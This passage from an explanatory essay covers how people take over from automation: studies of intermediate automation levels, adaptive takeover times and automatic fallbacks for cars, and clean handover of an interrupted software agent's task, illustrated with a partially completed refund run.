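Another approach is to leave people enough of the work that they never fall so far behind. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) tested ten ways of dividing a job between a person and a computer. They split the job into monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. Thirty students had to remove coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached the centre. In some sessions, the automation failed three times, and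 the student had to work by hand for a minute.

Students handled the most boxes when they planned and chose for themselves and the computer helped carry out their choices. They did worse when the computer also helped generate options, perhaps because considering its suggestions added to their work. But more boxes reached the centre when people did everything by hand than with any form of automation.

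The same researchers' *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports that people recovered better from failures when they had continued to do some of the physical work. People therefore needed to stay involved in carrying out actions, which was also where the computer helped most. Sharing that work between person and computer, as two of the ten arrangements did, may keep most of both benefits. However, moving boxes takes little expertise, and *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* reports somewhat mixed results from the few studies that had systematically tested such intermediate levels of automation.

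Keeping a person involved also has drawbacks. Bainbridge cites a study in which people did worse with a computer's help because they made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer's as well. Drivers asked to supervise constantly take over faster on average, but people can't sustain that attention for hours. For plant operators, Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice if that isn't feasible. Either kind of practice maintains skill, but it doesn't give an operator up-to-date knowledge of the plant when an alarm sounds hours later.

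### Adapting the time budget

Since drivers differ in how long they need to take over, Liang and colleagues propose that a car should predict this time and add a buffer. A driver with a phone in hand would get an earlier request than one watching the road.

The buffer added to a predicted takeover time should grow with the prediction. Suppose attentive drivers have a median takeover time of 2 seconds and distracted drivers 4 seconds, both with the spread of 0.6 used earlier. Allowing 8.1 seconds, which is 6.1 seconds more than the median, gives 99% of the attentive drivers enough time to respond. The same 6.1-second buffer gives distracted drivers 10.1 seconds, but about 6% of them would still be late. They need about 16 seconds to reach 99%, because with the same spread, doubling the median also doubles the slowest drivers' times.

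The car must also detect the problem early enough. At 130 km/h it travels about 360 metres in 10 seconds and 580 metres in 16. If its sensors can't detect a problem that far ahead and it has no other source of information, no adaptive system can give the driver that much time. The car then has to act beforehand, for example by driving more slowly or asking the driver to put the phone away. Liang and colleagues regard adaptive budgets as promising but say they need further study. A wrong prediction would shorten the time for someone who needed more.

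### A fallback that needs no person

Bainbridge gives a simple rule for when to rely on an operator taking over. A process that is easy and cheap to shut down should shut down automatically. If the process can be left alone for several minutes, an operator can work out what is happening and decide what to do. If it can fail within seconds, the response has to be automatic, whatever it costs. If a reliable automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

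For failures between these extremes, operators can sometimes gain time with a response that works for many faults, such as holding an aircraft's pitch and thrust steady. Operators need to practise the response often in a realistic simulator, and designers need to understand the possible failures well enough to know that it won't make any of them worse.

*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites two research groups that found drivers could hardly ever stabilise the car in certain situations and recommended stopping it automatically, without asking the driver to take over. In those situations, a request would only use up time and might lead the driver to interfere with the stop.

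A fallback can itself be dangerous. A car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind, and the fault that triggered the fallback may also have disabled the sensors or brakes the fallback needs. Designers have to test the fallback as thoroughly as the normal driving system. If it works, a late takeover leads to an unnecessary stop instead of a crash, and safety no longer depends on how quickly the slowest driver responds.

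### Handing back an unfinished software task

A software agent can usually wait for an answer, so a person seldom has to take over within seconds. The person still has to find out what the agent has done, and the task may be in a state that nobody would have chosen. For example, an agent paying refunds to 200 customers might stop partway through.

| Refunds | Status | What the person needs to do |
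|---|---|---|
| 120 | Paid and confirmed | Nothing, unless the amounts are wrong |
| 1 | Sent to the bank, but not confirmed | Check with the bank before trying again |
| 79 | Not started | Pay them by hand or restart the agent |

A message that the task is "60% complete" would not identify the one refund that needs attention. If the person taking over assumed that this refund had failed, they might pay it twice. Without a reliable list, checking every customer at a minute each would take them more than three hours.

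In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems and distinguished interruption, in which the user pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, in which the user controls the task directly. Both depend on whether the agent halts cleanly and whether it aborts the current step at once, finishes it, or undoes it. Aborting is fine when the agent is drafting an email, but if it is moving money between accounts, stopping after the withdrawal and before the deposit would be worse than finishing or reversing the transfer.

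Databases use transactions to group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. An agent that works across a bank, an email service and a company's own records can't put everything into one transaction, so its designer has to define safe stopping points between steps and choose a safe state for cases where waiting does harm. For example, an agent that has taken a website offline to update it should restore the old version before it waits overnight for an answer.

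The state may also change while the task is paused. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate ordinary software, notes that an agent's observations may be incomplete, delayed or out of date. A useful handover summary therefore includes when the agent last checked each important fact, as well as what it was asked to do, which steps it has completed, which have uncertain results, and why it stopped. The list of completed steps should come from the records of the bank or file system where possible, because the agent's own description may be wrong. Similarly, Feng and colleagues point out that displaying an agent's reasoning helps only if the display reflects what the agent is actually doing.

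Reversing completed steps is the software equivalent of a safe stop, but many actions can't be fully reversed. An agent can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can only ask a customer to return a mistaken refund, and it can't undo an email that someone has read. Designers can reduce this problem by putting irreversible steps last. In the refund task, the agent could prepare and check all 200 payments before sending any. If it stopped during preparation, the person could correct or discard the work without contacting any customers.

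The person should be able to keep the completed steps, undo selected ones, or return to an earlier point, and should see what each option would do before choosing. Undoing everything is not always best, even when it is possible. If the agent stopped because one customer's account number was missing, reversing 120 correct refunds would create more work and more chances for error. Feng and colleagues examined interfaces but did not test how well people take over with them, so designers still need to measure this. They could stop agents at awkward moments in a test environment and count how often people repeat a completed step, miss an unfinished one, or undo something they should have kept.
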